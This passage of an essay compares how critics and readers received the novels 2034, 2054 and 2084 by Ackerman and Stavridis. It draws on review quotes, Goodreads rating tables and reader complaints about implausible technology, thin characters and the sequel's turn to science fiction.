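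Publishers Weekly was, if anything, more favorable to *2054* than to *2034*. In 2021 its reviewer called *2034* "sobering" and recommended it to anyone who wanted a realistic look at a future world war, but noted that some of the potentially more exciting scenes happen offstage. The magazine's review of *2054* contains no complaints. Neither magazine names its reviewers, so different people may have judged each book, and the contrast may partly reflect their tastes.

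Martin Petersen, who once ran the CIA's office of East Asian analysis, reviewed *2034* for The Cipher Brief. *Reviewing 2034* gave the book four "trench coats" out of four for its clear warning, although Petersen found the characters "a bit wooden". He didn't much mind, because he thought people would read the book for its scenario and the characters were there to move events along. Votel, reviewing the sequel for the same site, valued it for the good character of the people in it. Votel was describing their morals rather than how well they were written, which was Petersen's concern, but a reader who finds the characters wooden is unlikely to take much hope from their decency.

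Petersen also asked whether *2034* was credible, and answered with a precedent. In 1925 the British author Hector Bywater published *The Great Pacific War*, which imagined a surprise Japanese attack on the United States. In war games in February 1932, Admiral Yarnell showed how Japan could surprise Pearl Harbor. His superiors dismissed the findings, while the Japanese high command reputedly read Bywater. Officers can test a scenario like that with existing ships and aircraft, but it is hard to think of a comparable exercise for a merger of human and machine minds.

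Other reviewers of *2034* largely agreed about what it was warning against, whereas critics of *2054* could not agree on whether its main danger was AI or civil war. James Farwell, reviewing *2034* in 2022 for PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University, recommended it to people who worry about human miscalculation, the same danger that Kirkus named. A reviewer for a US Air Force journal saw a warning about American hubris and found the story plausible and suspenseful enough to be chilling, despite "chronically stressed-out characters and numerous dramatic tropes". Huffman (2021), in *Veteran Authors Speculate on the Next World War in Novel '2034'*, enjoyed the plot and guessing which author had written which part.

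Penguin Random House's excerpts from Booklist show a similar difference. The publisher quotes the starred review of *2034* as calling the book a "dire, all-too-plausible warning", but for *2054* it chose a line about an enjoyable techno-thriller. It would probably have quoted any equally strong comment on plausibility in the second review.

### What the ratings can show

The figures below come from Goodreads, where readers give books one to five stars. *2034* had 17,491 ratings in February 2026, and *2054* had 3,142 in June.

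| Stars | *2034* | *2054* |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 4,834 (28%) | 484 (15%) |
| Four | 6,457 (37%) | 950 (30%) |
| Three | 4,451 (25%) | 1,210 (39%) |
| Two | 1,356 (8%) | 398 (13%) |
| One | 393 (2%) | 100 (3%) |
| Mean | 3.80 | 3.42 |

The gap between the mean ratings is 0.38, and with this many ratings, random variation would seldom move it by more than about 0.04. Most of the gap arises because *2054* has a smaller share of five-star ratings and a larger share of three-star ratings. One-star ratings are rare for both books, so fairly few readers hated *2054*, and the typical unhappy reader was underwhelmed.

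The gap is smaller on Apple Books, where *2034* averages 3.9 from about 1,000 ratings and *2054* averages 3.7 from 125. In April 2025, the sequel had an average of 3.29 from 176 reviews on StoryGraph, another site for tracking and rating books.

However, the people who rated *2054* were not a random sample of those who rated *2034*. Anyone who disliked the first book had little reason to read on, so the sequel should have had a friendlier audience. If only readers who had given *2034* at least three stars continued, their average rating would have fallen by 0.60, from 4.02 to 3.42. If only those who had given it four or five stars continued, their average would have fallen a full star, from 4.43.

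That calculation assumes that readers who continued were otherwise typical, and some plainly weren't. Charles read the second novel despite his complaints about the first. L.G. came to *2054* after hearing an interview with Stavridis and had never read *2034*. High expectations can also lower a score. Ricardo Motti wrote that *2034* had been his favourite book of the previous year and that *2054* would probably be his least favourite of the current year. Because Goodreads totals don't pair each reader's ratings of the two books, they can show that the sequel pleased its audience less than *2034* pleased its own, but not how far individual opinions fell.

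Some of the written reviews are also poor evidence. One of the earliest, a warm review from January 2024, is by the novelist Joanne Leedom-Ackerman, who is Ackerman's mother. Another reader pasted in a review by ChatGPT that attributes the novel to "Diane Ackerman" and describes a world transformed by the climate crisis.

The number of ratings is also a rough guide to readership. Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that *2034* had perhaps 300,000 or 400,000 readers. If that guess is right, about one reader in twenty has rated it on Goodreads, and the same proportion would give *2054* between 54,000 and 72,000 readers. This estimate is very loose, partly because *2034* had about five years to collect its ratings and *2054* had a little over two. Still, *2054* has probably reached far fewer people than *2034*.

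### What readers objected to

The most detailed complaint on Goodreads is a review from July 23, 2024. The reader hadn't thought much of *2034* as fiction but recommended it anyway, because a man with Stavridis's career was describing realistic military technology and how a war with China could spread. But *2054*, the reader wrote, "takes a hard turn toward science fiction", where the admiral's experience no longer helps. The reader answered "Maybe, but I doubt it" to the idea that enemies might soon kill people by remote gene editing, and would have preferred a book about swarms of cheap, AI-guided drones, the subject of a newspaper essay by Stavridis.

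Ken Richards made a similar point in July 2024, saying that the subjects were perhaps less within Ackerman and Stavridis's expertise. He thought the murder weapon came from conspiracy theorists' misunderstanding of mRNA vaccines and nanotechnology, and called it "handwavium", a joke name for a material that does whatever the plot needs. But he found the speculation about the Singularity interesting.

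The same July 23 reader noticed that people in 2054 make calls with holograms projected by implanted devices, yet still use laptops and landlines. The reader also thought the characters seemed oddly preoccupied with the 2020 coronavirus pandemic. Charles, who gave the book two stars out of five on StoryGraph, wrote that apart from the implants, automated taxis and advanced cell therapy "it might have been 2024". He was especially annoyed that three of the main characters lose communications in rural Brazil just when the plot requires it. He thought no handset on Earth would be out of reach by then, given how many satellite networks are already in orbit or under development.

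Implausible technology was already a common complaint about the first book, *2034*. On Goodreads, Robert Morris called its battle scenes "frankly laughable". Yang Ji argued that a ten-kiloton tactical nuclear bomb would destroy ten to twenty city blocks, not a city the size of Shanghai. He also said that the novel's Chinese forces lacked weapons that China had already paraded in 2019.

These objections are more specific than most of those to *2054*, because readers can look up and dispute the yield of a bomb but not the range of remote gene editing. Ackerman and Stavridis wanted to avoid such arguments in the second book, and largely did. But many readers didn't believe in the weapon, and the authors gave them few details that might have changed their minds.

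Readers of both novels also complained about thin characters. Yang Ji called those in *2034* "paper thin", and another Goodreads reader found them one-dimensional. Charles blamed the flat characters of *2054* on short chapters that keep changing viewpoint. In StoryGraph's survey of its users, 52 percent saw no strong character development and 26 percent did. Only 4 percent said character mainly drove the book, while 62 percent said plot did. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that he and Stavridis had wanted to write character-driven novels from the start, but most of these readers did not think *2054* was one. Only 8 percent called the book slow, which does not support the Goodreads complaints that it drags.

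The most useful criticism may be that the novel needed to be two books. Timothy Neesam thought the book was too short for both its political and AI plots, and a customer on Apple Books said that combining them "deprives each of sufficient treatment". Readers who wanted only one of the plots disagreed about which. Richard Becker thought the civil war would have made a thrilling story and complained that it came second to the Singularity. The reader YZ wanted more science fiction and was tired of "yapping about political conflict", and another reader, A A, wished the Singularity had been the looming threat.

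### Readers who preferred "2054" or believed its politics

J TC, who reviewed the sequel in Portuguese on Goodreads, had found *2034* disappointing and thought *2054* much better. J TC had expected more about the rivalry between America and China and was glad not to get it. The reviewer admired how the parallel stories cross, with the conclusion of one hidden in another, and called Kurzweil the great surprise. J TC also took up a disagreement that most other reviewers ignore, though a novel about merging people with machines depends on which side is right. Kurzweil thinks the right algorithms could reproduce human consciousness, whereas others hold that consciousness represents the body and cannot exist without one.

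A reader on Bookclubs, a site for reading groups, also enjoyed the sequel "maybe even more than 2034" and praised its character development. One advance reader on NetGalley's *Member Reviews* found it slower and more reflective than the first book and liked it less, while another called it thought-provoking and rather chilling.

Hunter Flamm read each novel in one sitting. He missed some of the "shock and awe" of *2034* but found the future in *2054*, particularly its politics, plausible and "too believable". He thought the chapters on the civil conflict were the most salient, and he saw the two parties' rival definitions of truth as a metaphor for America in 2024. Others found the politics too familiar. The July 23 reader thought the authors had done little more than move the January 6 riot forward by thirty-three years.

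### The authors' replies

Ackerman and Stavridis anticipated several of these objections in their main interviews, which they gave in March 2024, before most of the reviews appeared. Stavridis told Publishers Weekly that *2054* was harder to write than *2034* because it is set further in the future and its issues are more complicated than a war between two countries. He also said that the hardest part of putting his career into fiction was staying within the bounds of classified material, since he still has a high-level clearance. That may help explain why the first book carried more authority, since readers of a naval war story by Stavridis can suspect that he knows more than he is telling them. His acknowledged source on the Singularity, however, is Kurzweil's book, which is publicly available.

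Ackerman presented the turn towards science fiction as deliberate. He told the Carnegie Council audience that the trilogy "shapeshifts", moving from a near future much like the present to a distant one that feels like science fiction, while the same families connect the books. This explains the change of genre, but it also means the trilogy relies on its characters to keep readers who were drawn by the naval story, and many of those readers found the characters thin.

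Stavridis defended the lack of technical detail by pointing to Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, a novel about artificial intelligence set in a world not very different from ours. He thinks the best novels about the future avoid explaining their machines. The example only partly supports him. Ishiguro's narrator is herself an artificial being, so readers spend the whole book with her and don't need to know how she works. The AI in *2054* introduces itself in a prologue of a page and a half, and then the characters have to guess what killed the president. Ackerman and Stavridis could have kept the technology vague and still given readers more time with the AI.

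Ackerman also said that the distant setting freed the second book from the day's headlines. The chapters on civil conflict are an exception. The July 23 reader suspected that the Capitol riot had influenced them, and Stavridis acknowledged that it had.

Calling the books cautionary seems to help their ratings a little. Yang Ji first gave *2034* one star, then raised his rating to two after watching an interview in which the authors explained that they had written a cautionary tale. He still thought the fighting made no sense.

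### A war with steps and a change without them

"2034" is easier to use as a warning because readers can work backwards from the catastrophe, as Stavridis hopes they will, through the decisions that led to it. An American ship stops to help a disabled trawler, the crew finds suspicious electronics aboard, and the navy keeps the boat. China offers to arrange the return of a captured American jet in exchange for the trawler. Each side then misjudges how far the other will go. Someone could have let the trawler leave, accepted the exchange, or refused to answer sunken ships with nuclear weapons.

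The Singularity in *2054* offers few such points. The AI wakes, chooses a target and kills him, and it is hard to say who should have acted differently. The political half of the book is more like *2034*. Slake could have told the truth about the president's collapse, and his party could have stopped him from seeking a fourth term. That may be why readers such as Flamm found those chapters the strongest.

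A warning can set out clear steps and still get them wrong. Bywater expected the surprise attack in the Panama Canal Zone, but it came at Pearl Harbor. Yang Ji's most serious charge against *2034* is that Ackerman and Stavridis don't understand Chinese strategy or nuclear posture. If he is right, a leader who studied the book's escalation would learn the wrong lessons.

*2054* has the opposite problem. The reviewer at Starfarer's Cafe suspects that even our worst fears about the Singularity fall short of what would happen. If so, any novelist who gave it stakes as definite as a burning city would probably be giving it the wrong ones. But readers can hardly prepare for a danger that nobody can describe, and most of those who wrote about *2054* had more to say about American politics than about the Singularity.

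### The return to war in "2084"

Ackerman and Stavridis returned to the subject of open warfare in *2084*, published in May 2026. In the novel, a group of equatorial nations ruined by climate change attacks the United States, which has China as an uncertain ally. Publishers Weekly (2026) calls the novel "equal parts haunting and entertaining". Zacks, a former CIA officer, gave it four trench coats out of four, the same score Petersen gave *2034*.

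The AI in the third novel is also easier to grasp. Beginner's Mind, a system run from India, plans the equatorial alliance's strategy and tactics. At a crucial moment Joko, the Indonesian commander, changes a feint the system designed, because he can tell how the enemy will interpret it. Zacks was pleased that intelligence from a human source also set off events the system could not anticipate. He concluded that human decisions still determine who wins. In *2054*, the AI takes the decisive action itself and the humans spend the book catching up. The third novel is therefore much more comforting about machines, although its planner is a much more modest kind of AI.

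Zacks also enjoyed finding that Brooks Brothers, the clothing chain, is still open in the novel's Washington. Readers of "2034" had been much less charmed by that book's laptops and landlines.

Eight days after publication, *2084* had only 40 ratings on Goodreads, with a mean of 3.75. That is too few to show whether readers like it more than *2054* or less than *2034*. Two of the first five reviewers to write about it complained of a deus ex machina, an ending settled by something from outside the story. One of them also objected that the book explained no actual weapons systems, tactics or strategy. A more admiring reviewer praised the portrait of Kasem Al-Jabari, a former military interpreter whom neither Publishers Weekly nor Zacks mentions in describing the novel.
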